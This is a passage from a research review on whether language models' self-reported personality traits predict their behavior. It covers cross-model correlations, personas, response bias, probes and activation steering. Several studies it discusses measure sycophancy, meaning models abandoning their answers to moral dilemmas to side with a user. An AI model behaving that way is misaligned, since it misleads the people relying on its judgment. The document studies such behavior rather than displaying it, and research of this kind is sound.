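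All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Within each trait, the self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked in behavior. Only the ranking result bears on a between-model correlation, because if every model understated its impulsiveness by the same amount, their scores would all be too low but their ranking would still be correct.

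Differences in level can even have opposite signs in different studies. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared questionnaires with behavior in concrete scenarios for nine models. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was on negative urgency (the tendency to act rashly when upset), where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they acted. Behavior also varied with the register of the language in the scenario. A model's profiles over 20 traits had a mean correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios in the same register, but 0.76 between different registers, and 0.37 in the worst case. When a model's profiles differ greatly between registers, its questionnaire answers can't closely match its behavior in all of them.

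*The Personality Illusion* tested whether models' self-reported traits predicted their behavior on five tasks in the direction that studies of people would suggest. The direction matched about as often as expected by chance for small and mid-sized models, and only sporadically for the largest. This test is harder than one for cross-method agreement alone, because a questionnaire could predict a model's behavior well through a pattern that doesn't occur in people.

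*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* correlates methods across the traits of one model. It found an average rank correlation of 0.74 between two questionnaires on values, but only about 0.3 between either questionnaire and the probabilities a model gave to realistic replies. Two questionnaires could reach 0.74 on this test without agreeing on whether one model values power more than another does.

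### How much models differ

Low correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how much the models differ. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, measured this in the largest sample, 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed the content of five questionnaires for the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The original human items were unsuitable for models, but adapted items could be suitable. When they gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of 0.92 or more.

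Comparisons with people also suggest that models' trait scores fall in a narrow range. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), model and human scores overlapped most on extraversion. On the other four traits, including neuroticism reverse-scored as emotional stability, model scores were generally higher and more concentrated than human scores.

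Contreras, by contrast, found clear differences between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation across models ranged from 0.32 for deference to 0.66 for responsiveness. Responsiveness scores ranged from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. A share of variance compares the differences between models with all the other variation in the scores, while a standard deviation between models doesn't. Suppose that differences between models made up 3% of the variance in single answers and that the rest was independent noise. The average of n answers would then have a reliability of

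$$\frac{0.03n}{0.03n + 0.97}$$

This is 0.03 for one answer, 0.48 for 30 and 0.90 for 300. Thirty runs of a scale with 10 to 29 items, as in Contreras's study, give at least 300 answers, so they can separate models whose single answers overlap almost completely. These values are too high if the other 97% includes lasting effects of wording, because repeating the same items doesn't average those effects out.

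The items also affect how much models differ. Contreras chose topics on which earlier research had found differences between models, such as refusing harmless requests. Developers have less reason to train different levels of neuroticism into their models, since most probably want an assistant that seems calm and agreeable. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training moved Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits. If most developers train toward the same traits, their models will get similar scores.

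Contreras also gave the 25 models a human Big Five questionnaire and reports that it separated them on every trait. But the profiles are in units of the standard deviation between models, so the spread looks equally wide on every trait, however small it is. The internal consistency of the scales is better evidence, because it would be near zero if models differed only by noise. It was between 0.72 and 0.80 for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, and 0.63 for agreeableness. For extraversion it was only 0.17, because models tended to agree both with statements that they were outgoing and with statements that they weren't. So models show some consistent differences even on human items, at least when each answer is averaged over 30 runs.

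These findings suggest different explanations for different null results. If a Big Five questionnaire fails to predict behavior across models, range restriction is a reasonable explanation, since the models may hardly differ on the trait. It is a poor explanation for Contreras's result on guardedness. Self-reported guardedness ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 and barely changed between runs, and the human ratings were reliable enough to correlate at 0.63 with the judges. Both methods showed differences between the models, but not the same ones. The null result for deference is less clear, because every model scored below 2 and the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so low spread could account for much of it.

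Models may also differ little in their behavior. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families and counted how many recommended the same action. Average agreement never fell below 83%, even for situations that split human annotators evenly. When models nearly always give the same advice, a questionnaire has few differences in behavior to predict, which may have contributed to the poor rankings in that study.

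### Response habits that look like traits

A wide spread of self-reports doesn't have to come from the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the trait from response bias in 56 models. They compared answers to ordinary items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with answers to reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". Let θ be a model's trait level, b its bias toward high or low numbers, and m the midpoint of the scale. Its average answers to the two kinds of item are then

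$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

apart from noise. Trait differences push the two averages in opposite directions, and differences in bias push them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance over subjects is Var(b) − Var(θ), so the sign of the correlation shows which is larger. With ρ for the correlation, the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

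The correlations for the Big Five ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the differences between people and 81 to 90% of the differences between models. Five models each gave the same number for every item, but the correlations among the models stayed positive without them.

A questionnaire with equal numbers of reversed and non-reversed items cancels this bias in its total score, but many questionnaires aren't balanced. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between items was 0.61 in those with few or no reversed items and near zero in balanced ones. High internal consistency in an unbalanced questionnaire could therefore come entirely from the bias.

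Behavioral tasks have the same weakness. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model biased toward the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Whether this bias raises or lowers a cross-method correlation depends on whether the same models have it in both methods. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within self-reports or within tasks than between them, so much of it would act as noise specific to one method. If 85% of the variance in a questionnaire score is bias of this kind, even a perfect measure of behavior would correlate with the score at only √0.15, or about 0.39.

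About half of Contreras's original statements were reversed, but few of those remained in the boldness and verbosity scales. The verbosity scale is therefore less protected than most against a bias toward agreeing with statements, and verbosity was the only trait on which self-report came close to human ratings. But this bias could explain the correlation only if the models that tend to agree were also the ones that people find wordy.

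Some differences between models are not habits of this kind. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models repeatedly rate words on 14 qualities. They separated each model's particular reactions to particular words from the ratings that models share and from each model's general tendency to rate high or low. These reactions made up 16.9% of the variance, more than chance would produce. Models therefore do have individual patterns, but a pattern in rating words needn't correspond to any trait in a personality questionnaire.

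### One component behind many questionnaires

Reversed items don't remove every shared influence. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), 50 models answered 45 questionnaires on topics ranging from empathy to conspiracy beliefs. Each model received one summary score per questionnaire, and principal component analysis found the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next accounted for 12.0%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with the first component.

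A component like this makes questionnaires correlate whatever they are meant to measure. If two questionnaires correlate with it at p and q and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at pq. The absolute correlation with the component was 0.946 for a questionnaire on empathy and 0.913 for one on the need for closure (a dislike of ambiguity). That alone implies an absolute correlation of about 0.86 between the two questionnaires. Someone who expected the traits to be related could easily take this as confirmation.

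The same problem affects two questionnaires for one trait. Imagine a second empathy questionnaire that correlates at 0.90 with the first and also at 0.90 with the component. The component alone implies a correlation of 0.946 × 0.90 = 0.85. Removing its influence from both questionnaires leaves a partial correlation of

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.85}{\sqrt{1-0.946^2}\;\sqrt{1-0.90^2}} \approx 0.34$$

This correction turns an apparently excellent result into a modest one. It can also go too far, because differences in empathy may themselves cause models to differ on the component, and removing the component then removes those differences too. Researchers should at least report how strongly the empathy questionnaires correlate with questionnaires on unrelated traits, the comparison that Campbell and Fiske recommended.

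Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items in each questionnaire by how strongly they followed its main line of variation among the models, rather than using the questionnaire's own scoring key. This probably favors whatever the questionnaires have in common, so the 47.1% figure might be lower with conventional scores.

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. Models differed less on some items when told to answer as a typical human, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. People who did not know the models' answers also rated the content of 300 items. Items about inner life tended to be associated with one end of the component, and socially desirable items with the other. But six of these content ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to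 the component.

A tendency to claim experiences could easily produce a correlation between a questionnaire on empathy and one on anxiety. It has no obvious effect on how many cards a model turns over in a gambling game, so a modest correlation between a questionnaire and the game may be better evidence for a trait than a high correlation between two questionnaires.

### Training and capability

Differences between groups of models can also produce a correlation, as with the base checkpoints and assistants discussed earlier. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can create such groups. For example, one developer might train more heavily for caution than others, so that its models both describe themselves as careful and give careful advice.

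Differences in capability can also create correlations between methods if weak models choose ratings and gambles almost at random, while strong ones describe themselves as cautious and avoid risk. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models with fewer than 25 billion parameters were often only slightly better than chance at choosing the action most people preferred. Size doesn't fully predict these problems, though. In Meyer and colleagues' study, response bias was only weakly related to size among the 46 open models, and the ten proprietary models were less biased but not free of bias.

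Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores may not remove much of the difference between models. On the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Contreras tested whether a model's country of origin, architecture or size predicted its self-reports and found no effect that remained significant after correction, though some of the groups were very small. Leaving out any one developer didn't change the sign of any correlation of 0.20 or more.

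### Why probes are hard to compare across models

Self-reports and behavior can be scored on the same scale for every model, but probe readings have no common scale because the size of a model's activations has no fixed meaning. If a researcher multiplied every activation in a layer by ten and divided the weights that use them by ten, the model would produce the same text, but the probe reading would be ten times larger. So if risk-taking probes read 3 in one model and 14 in another, the difference doesn't show that the second model is more inclined to take risks. Researchers usually can't even apply the same probe to both models, because their layers may contain different numbers of activations and the activations play different roles.

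The usual solution is to standardize within each model by subtracting its average reading and dividing by its standard deviation. *Don't Ask* does this, and reports how many standard deviations a rating changes for each standard deviation of change in the probe reading within a model. This removes the arbitrary units and works well for testing whether ratings and probe readings move together within a model. But it also sets every model's average to zero, which removes the differences that a between-model correlation needs. A correlation over those averages is undefined (zero divided by zero), as it is with a single subject.

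A possible way around this is to give every model its own reference points. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prompt a model to express a trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally, and record the average activations each time. Call these averages h₊, h₋ and h₀. The model's neutral position on the line between the two extremes is

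$$c = \frac{(h_0 - h_-)\cdot(h_+ - h_-)}{(h_+ - h_-)\cdot(h_+ - h_-)}$$

The value c is 0 at the low end and 1 at the high end. Multiplying all activations by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator of c by 100, so c doesn't change. Another language model then rates the replies at the two extremes from 0 to 100, and these ratings are used to convert c into a trait score. If the low and high extremes are rated 20 and 80 and c is 0.25, the score is 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35.

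This solves the problem of units but leaves two others. When asked to be extraverted, one model may become much more extraverted while another becomes only slightly more talkative, so the same c can represent different amounts of the trait. The judge's ratings are meant to correct for this, but they make the score partly a measure of rated behavior, so correlating it with an LLM judge's ratings of other replies would no longer compare two independent methods.

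Some models also refuse to write examples of one extreme of a trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built probe directions for 53 traits in two open models, and one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the examples needed for "evil". They compared the models using a judge's ratings rather than raw readings. The judge rated how strongly each trait appeared in the models' normal output, and they measured how much the rating rose when they added the trait's direction to the activations.

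No study appears to have correlated probe scores with self-reports or human ratings across a sample of models. Zeng and colleagues used two models, and Ma and colleagues compared their scores with questionnaires on three, mainly to see which method was more stable when the wording changed. A larger study is feasible. Meyer and colleagues ran 46 models with public weights, and a researcher could compute an anchored score for each. The results might not extend to the proprietary models that many people use, because outside researchers can't read those models' activations.

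## Studies that vary the prompt of one model

When every subject is the same model with a different prompt, the subjects can't differ in size, developer or training. But the text that makes them differ usually stays in the prompt during both measurements.

### Fifty biographies and two questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and published a journal version in 2025. They created 1,250 simulated profiles by combining 50 short biographies with five phrases for introducing a questionnaire item and five ways of presenting the answer options, such as numbers from 1 to 5 or letters from A to E. Each of 18 models answered 419 items under every profile. Of these items, 300 came from a long Big Five questionnaire, 44 from a short one, and the rest from 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each item appeared on its own, so earlier answers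 couldn't influence later ones.

Averaged over the five traits, the correlation across profiles between the two Big Five questionnaires was 0.90 in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. It was between −0.01 and 0.05 in the six base models, and between 0.28 and 0.87 in the instruction-tuned versions of those models.

The near-zero correlations don't show that the questionnaires measure different things, because a base model may continue the text without answering as the person in the biography. Its 1,250 profiles would then be repeated measurements of one subject. In the base version of PaLM, even responses to items for the same trait were often inconsistent.

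The correlation of 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods are self-reports and use the same prompt. If a biography leads the model to describe a sociable person, the model will agree with statements about enjoying company on both questionnaires, whether or not it would write or act more sociably. Similarly, if letters lead the model to choose more extreme options than numbers do, both scores may shift together whenever the answer format changes.

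Serapio-García and colleagues compared the correlations for the same trait with those for different traits, ignoring sign. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same-trait correlations averaged 0.84, which was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits, so different traits on different questionnaires still correlated at about 0.56. For Flan-PaLM 540B, different traits correlated at about 0.39. Some of this correlation may be real, since the Big Five traits are weakly related in people, but the prompts evidently changed several traits at once.

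### Questionnaires and social media posts

The 11 additional tests were also questionnaires, so Serapio-García and colleagues added a different kind of measurement. They had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts, then scored the posts with an existing tool that estimates personality from text. For this test, they added adjectives such as "anxious" or "talkative" to the biographies, so that each prompt set one trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies made 2,250 prompts, and each prompt produced both a questionnaire score and a score for the posts.

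The two scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. Because the two methods are unlike, this agreement shows that a persona can change more than ratings. But an instruction to be extremely anxious specifies what a model should write as clearly as it specifies which ratings to choose. At the highest neuroticism setting, Flan-PaLM 540B's posts often contained words such as "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous".

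The prompted level alone could account for most of the agreement between the questionnaire and post scores. It correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.80 or more in 11 of the 12 models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, and with the post scores at 0.68 to 0.82 in the four models that wrote posts. If the prompted level were the only link between the two scores, correlations of 0.90 and 0.75 with it would imply a correlation of about 0.68 between them. The comparison with the observed agreement is rough because the correlations with the prompted level cover only the 450 prompts aimed at each trait.

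The comparison with people is also uneven, because people in the earlier study differed as people ordinarily do, while the prompts ran from one extreme to the other. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the lowest and highest settings produced questionnaire scores 3.67 points apart, out of a possible 4. By Pearson's formula for a change in range, a spread 2.2 times as wide would raise a correlation of 0.38 to 0.67 even if the underlying relationship between posts and questionnaire scores were no closer. The test also didn't use the plain biographies, so it doesn't show whether the milder differences among the original 1,250 profiles would be detectable in posts.

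### How much of a score a persona can supply

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores comes from the persona. They told seven models to act as a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, or gave them no persona. They worded each persona in three ways and ran each combination about 50 times. In each run, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD scale, scored from 0 to 36, and wrote a first-person account of a workday.

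Three language models provided the study's observer reports by reading the accounts, without seeing the persona, and filling in an observer version of the scale. All three were also among the seven models that played the personas. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the accounts, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the language models (0.95, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.99).

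Personas explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer reports. The choice of model explained only 0.3% and 2.6%, and the wording of the persona less than 1% of either. The personas moved the average self-report from 1.2 to 29.0, a range so wide that almost any other influence would explain little of the variance. With the moderate persona alone, average self-reports still varied across models, from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for GPT OSS.

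Personas this far apart almost guarantee a high cross-method correlation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues studied stability rather than correlation, but their averages and standard deviations can be used to estimate the correlation roughly. If self-reports and observer reports were unrelated among runs with the same persona, pooling the low, moderate and high personas would still give a correlation of about 0.90. That correlation would come entirely from the differences between the three persona descriptions, even though the pool contains more than 3,000 runs.

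The runs without a persona are more informative about the models themselves. Their average self-report score was 14.7, not far below the moderate persona's 18.5, but their average observer-report score was only 2.2, compared with 15.6 for the moderate persona. The self-reports in these runs indicated moderate symptoms that hardly appeared in the models' accounts. The personas brought the results of the two methods closer together by specifying both what to report and what to write.

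Even then, the agreement weakened over time. In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, self-reports for the high-symptom persona rose by 0.2 points, while observer reports fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The fall was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to topics that don't reveal symptoms, or that the raters may judge longer texts differently. The models may also have gradually stopped acting the part. Self-reports wouldn't show this, because a model can restate the description in its prompt at any point.

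### Grids of settings

A parameter grid doesn't give the model a character to describe, but there is also little reason to expect it to change the model's traits. *The Personality Illusion* used three system prompts, an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions", which hardly call for different personalities. There is no reason to expect a random seed that produces agreeable ratings to also produce agreeable behavior in a different task. Temperature mainly changes how variable the answers are. Most of the 27 combinations are therefore repetitions of nearly the same subject.

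The study reduced the variation further by testing behavior only in post-trained models, because their profiles were more stable. Post-training lowered the variability of Big Five scores by 40% and of self-regulation scores by 45%. Using only post-trained models is sensible for describing a model, but the reduced variation makes correlations harder to detect.

Across 12 models and five tasks, about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Noise alone would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the settings may have moved some scores together. But only 52% of the significant links were in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance. The analysis also gave each system prompt and temperature its own average, which is standard for repeated measurements but here removes some of the little variation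 that might have been systematic.

### A persona aimed at one trait

*The Personality Illusion* then replaced the neutral prompts with personas that targeted a trait. In one experiment, the models received an agreeable persona and were tested for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Each model answered a moral dilemma, saw a user's opposing view and answered again. Its score was how often it switched to the user's side. In the other experiment, the models received a persona with strong self-regulation and played the card game.

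The main results are logistic regression coefficients of 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. The regressions use the model's scores to predict whether it had the persona. With the other self-reported traits held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03. A reader could easily tell from the questionnaire which runs had the persona, but could only guess from the moral dilemmas.

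The study tried three ways of writing each persona and still mostly found no significant effect on behavior. The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant at the upper end. For the self-regulation persona and the card game, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.20 and was never significant. A persona that changes only the self-reports would also lower any correlation that other subjects might have shown.

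One explanation is that the model describes a persona better than it acts on it. Many questionnaire items nearly restate an agreeable persona, so the model only has to recognize the similarity. In a moral dilemma, it has to work out what an agreeable person would do, and its training may have pushed it toward a particular answer regardless of the persona. Another explanation is that agreeable people don't necessarily change their minds about moral questions when someone disagrees. In that case, the persona could have worked and the task would be a poor measure of agreeableness. Separating these explanations would require measuring a behavior more closely tied to the trait, such as how politely the model disagrees.

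The questionnaire results were also less specific than the main figure suggests. The self-regulation persona was easier to detect from conscientiousness scores (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8) than from self-regulation scores (2.2 to 2.9), and it was associated with lower openness. A single adjective in a prompt can therefore shift several traits at once.

### The same conversation and separate ones

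In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik and colleagues tried to find out which features of the earlier design had caused the poor results. They tested 11 models on the card game, the moral dilemmas, and tests of honesty and implicit bias. In the honesty test, each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. In the implicit bias test, each model matched words for social groups with other words and was scored on how stereotyped the matches were.

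They also changed the questionnaire by adding items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior to the Big Five items. This theory predicts a specific act from a person's intention to do it, which depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five item might be about whether the model is generally cautious, while a planned-behavior item is about whether it intends to turn cards carefully in this game.

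The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose a model and one of 27 combinations of settings, or one of 30 personas.
2. Give the model a questionnaire about a policy for the task, such as relying on its own judgment or deferring when uncertain. Repeat with the other policy.
3. Give it the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one with the same settings or persona.
4. Correlate the two scores within each model, over 54 data points for the grid or 60 for the personas, and average the correlations over models.

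No prompt told the model to act consistently with its answers. The behavior score measured how well the model's actions fitted the policy in the questionnaire.

| Task | Same conversation, grid | Same conversation, personas | Separate conversations, grid | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
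| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Personas raised it only to 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. For honesty, most of the correlation remained in separate conversations, but it was lower with personas than with the grid. When all the tasks were combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, and personas lowered it in both. Personas did not produce a clearly positive correlation in any of the other models.

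An average correlation can also hide large differences between models. On honesty in separate conversations, the average of 0.53 came mainly from three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or less.

### How an answer primes an action

A questionnaire can strongly influence models' behavior, even when nobody has asked them to follow the policy it mentions. After a questionnaire about seeking gains, models turned 18.9 cards on average, more than double the 8.9 they turned in a new conversation with no questionnaire. After one about being loss-averse, they turned 8.1.

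Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the task can change behavior. When the Big Five questionnaire was in the conversation, models turned 13.2 cards instead of 8.9 and changed their answers to 17% of the moral dilemmas instead of 55%. But Big Five scores didn't correlate with behavior. A shift in behavior can create a correlation only if it varies with the ratings across data points.

The two policies can produce a positive correlation even if ratings and behavior are unrelated within each policy. After the questionnaire about independent judgment, models changed none of their answers to the dilemmas, which fits that policy perfectly. After the questionnaire about deferring, they changed 43% of their answers, which fits that policy less than half the time. If a model also rates independent judgment higher than deferring, its data points form one cluster with high ratings and a good fit,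 and another with lower ratings and a poorer fit.

When the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, the policy in the questionnaire can't affect the task. Models then changed 55% of their answers, so their behavior had a fit of about 0.45 with independence and 0.55 with deferring. The gap between the clusters shrank to almost zero and slightly reversed, consistent with the correlation of −0.07.

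Kocielnik and colleagues confirm that the data points for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias form two such clusters. They also compared the difference between a model's ratings of the two policies under one setting with the corresponding difference in behavior. For sycophancy, these differences correlated at −0.02, so the original 0.47 mostly reflects a gap between two versions of a questionnaire. For the card game, they correlated at 0.46, and the data points also showed a gradual relation within each policy. The card game had the lowest correlation of the three tasks expected to show a positive one, but it may provide the best evidence that stronger intentions go with stronger behavior. However, this evidence comes from shared conversations, so the intentions may have primed the behavior.

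The negative correlations for implicit bias probably have a similar origin. Models said they intended to sort words without bias, and were less inclined to say they would sort them quickly and intuitively. Their word matches were about equally stereotyped under both policies, so they departed further from the unbiased policy, which they had endorsed more strongly. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it. A simpler reading is that the models' behavior stayed the same while the questionnaire changed.

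The honesty result is also hard to interpret because its two policies, being well calibrated and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites, and no single behavior score covers both. If a model prefers the first policy and also happens to score better on it, the correlation will be positive in any conversation, even if no setting made the model more honest than another. Kocielnik and colleagues treat their conclusion about honesty as provisional.

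They recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict how a model will behave in use, since a deployed model won't usually have just filled in a questionnaire. Separating the conversations removes the priming, but then only the settings or the persona can make both scores vary together.

### Whether the differences come back

A difference between subjects can produce agreement between measures taken in separate conversations only if it persists from one conversation to the next. Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this persistence by giving each questionnaire twice, in separate conversations with the same settings or persona, and correlating the two sets of scores within each model. If this retest correlation is R, then a share R of the variance in scores is stable and the rest is noise. Even a perfect measure of behavior could then have a correlation of at most √R with the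 questionnaire. The table gives R, with √R in brackets.

| Questionnaire score | Grid | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.01 (0.10) | 0.61 (0.78) |
| Extraversion | 0.02 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.57) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 (0.17) | 0.06 (0.24) |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.17 (0.41) |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 (0.32) | 0.14 (0.37) |
| Intention | 0.53 (0.73) | 0.67 (0.82) |
| Attitude | 0.62 (0.79) | 0.76 (0.87) |

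Almost none of the variation in Big Five scores across the grid was repeatable. A model that rated itself as more open than usual under one combination of settings was no more likely to do so when it ran again under the same combination. Even a good questionnaire would therefore be expected to show a Big Five correlation near zero over a grid in separate conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that the Big Five scores had no floor or ceiling effects and that the 11 models differed reliably from one another. But the correlations in question are within models, and scores can differ reliably between models while varying only by chance within each one.

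The planned-behavior scores were much more repeatable, partly because the data points include both policies and a model that prefers one policy tends to prefer it again. The grid was therefore not an equally stringent test of the two questionnaires.

Personas made self-reports more stable, especially for openness, but the agreement between self-reports and behavior didn't improve correspondingly. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that giving a model a persona may change its self-reports without changing its behavior. This fits the earlier result for the agreeable persona, but the personas they used may differ too little in sycophancy to test the conclusion. They selected the 30 descriptions automatically to minimize overlap in wording. Most describe a job or an interest, and they include a makeup artist, a former Olympic discus thrower, a TV set designer and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy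 politicians. There is no obvious reason for a discus thrower to defer to other people's moral opinions more often than a set designer does. If the personas hardly differ in sycophancy, range restriction will make the correlation low even if the model enacts every persona faithfully.

The spread of the scores supports this doubt. On a scale from 1 to 5, personas raised the average standard deviation within a model from 0.21 to 0.36 for openness, but only from 0.13 to 0.16 for agreeableness. Agreement may also appear where a trait does vary. In the same conversation, openness correlated with the number of cards at 0.06 over the grid and at 0.21 over personas. The interval for this increase runs from −0.08 to 0.39, so it could easily be due to chance.

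Across these studies, personas seem to affect writing more than decisions. Trait adjectives changed the tone of social media posts, and ADHD personas changed accounts of a workday, about as clearly as they changed the ratings. The same kind of instruction had little effect on choices in the moral dilemmas or the card game. A model can express a character in every sentence of a post or personal account, but it may have hardly any chance to do so when choosing between two answers. Good agreement between ratings and writing would reassure a company that wants a chatbot with a friendly tone, but not one that wants an agent to be careful with money.

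### Broad traits and single acts

Some of the null results may be due more to the questionnaires than to the models. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which people's broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above about 0.20, while the intention to perform a behavior correlates with it at about 0.47. A person can be agreeable in general and still refuse to give way on a moral question. If a Big Five questionnaire predicts single acts poorly in people, its failure to predict them in language models isn't evidence of a special gap between the models' self-reports and their behavior.

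The better-matched planned-behavior questionnaire performed better. In the same conversation, the best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy and the card game, far below the planned-behavior scores. But the comparison was uneven, because the planned-behavior items named a policy and the behavior score measured fit with that policy, so only this questionnaire could gain from differences between policies. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that their design favors it, and say they wanted to test the advantage of being specific. In separate conversations, the questionnaire's advantage disappeared for sycophancy and was small for the card game.

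The weakness of broad traits only partly explains the results of *The Personality Illusion*. If the true correlation between a trait and a task were 0.20, a test with 27 runs would find a significant result only about one time in six, which would account for the small share of significant links in the study. But the estimated correlation would have the right sign about 84% of the time, whereas in the study between 45% and 62% of links had the right sign, depending on the trait.

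Noise in the grid could explain the rest. If only 5% of the variation in self-reports persists between conversations, as the retests suggest, a correlation of 0.20 shrinks to 0.20 × √0.05, or about 0.04. The sign would then be right about 59% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the results. This is only an estimate, because the two studies used different sets of models. Still, a grid like this one probably couldn't detect traits that influence behavior as weakly as people's do.

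The Big Five scores may also predict differences between models, which a within-model correlation can't measure. Across the 11 models in the later study, those with higher average neuroticism turned fewer cards (a standardized slope of 0.63, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.05), although there was no such relation within the models. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could therefore help people choose between models. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested eight pairs of traits and tasks, and the only other significant result between models, for openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction to what they expected.

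Neither study combined a questionnaire about a specific behavior with personas written to differ in that behavior. For sycophancy, a researcher could write 30 characters who range from stubborn to deferential without using the questionnaire's words, then measure intention and behavior in separate conversations. A low correlation between the two would be much harder to blame on noise, priming or irrelevant personas, but a high one could still come from the model's knowledge of what such characters say and do. To help check this, researchers could record probe readings under the different system prompts, or steer the model on the same task, which leaves the prompt's text unchanged.

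## Studies that steer a model's activations

Steering doesn't require a character description in the prompt, so if self-reports and behavior still rise together, the model can't be repeating a description. But researchers have to construct the steering direction, usually from text or choices that resemble one of the measures, and it may affect much more than the trait it is named after.

### From two sets of examples to a dose

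The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect two sets of examples that differ on the trait. They can be instructions to take or avoid risks, replies in two different tones, or situations in which the model itself chose differently.
2. Run the model on both sets and average its activations within each. The difference between the two averages is the direction.
3. Add the direction at several doses during both the questionnaire and the task, including negative doses that push toward the opposite end of the trait, and score every measure at every dose.

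If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and h is the model's activation at some layer, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\sigma\hat{v}$$

Here α is the dose and σ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along v̂. Kocielnik and colleagues included σ in their steering study of risk-taking because adding a vector of the same length can be a large change in one model and a negligible one in another. They steered every second layer through the middle of the network. Their basic measure is the swing, which is the score at α = 1 minus the score at α = −1.

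Steering is attractive because both measurements receive the same intervention at the same strength. The questionnaire and the game can be in separate conversations, which prevents priming, and the steering still links them far more strongly than a shared temperature or random seed would.

### A perfect correlation from a tiny effect

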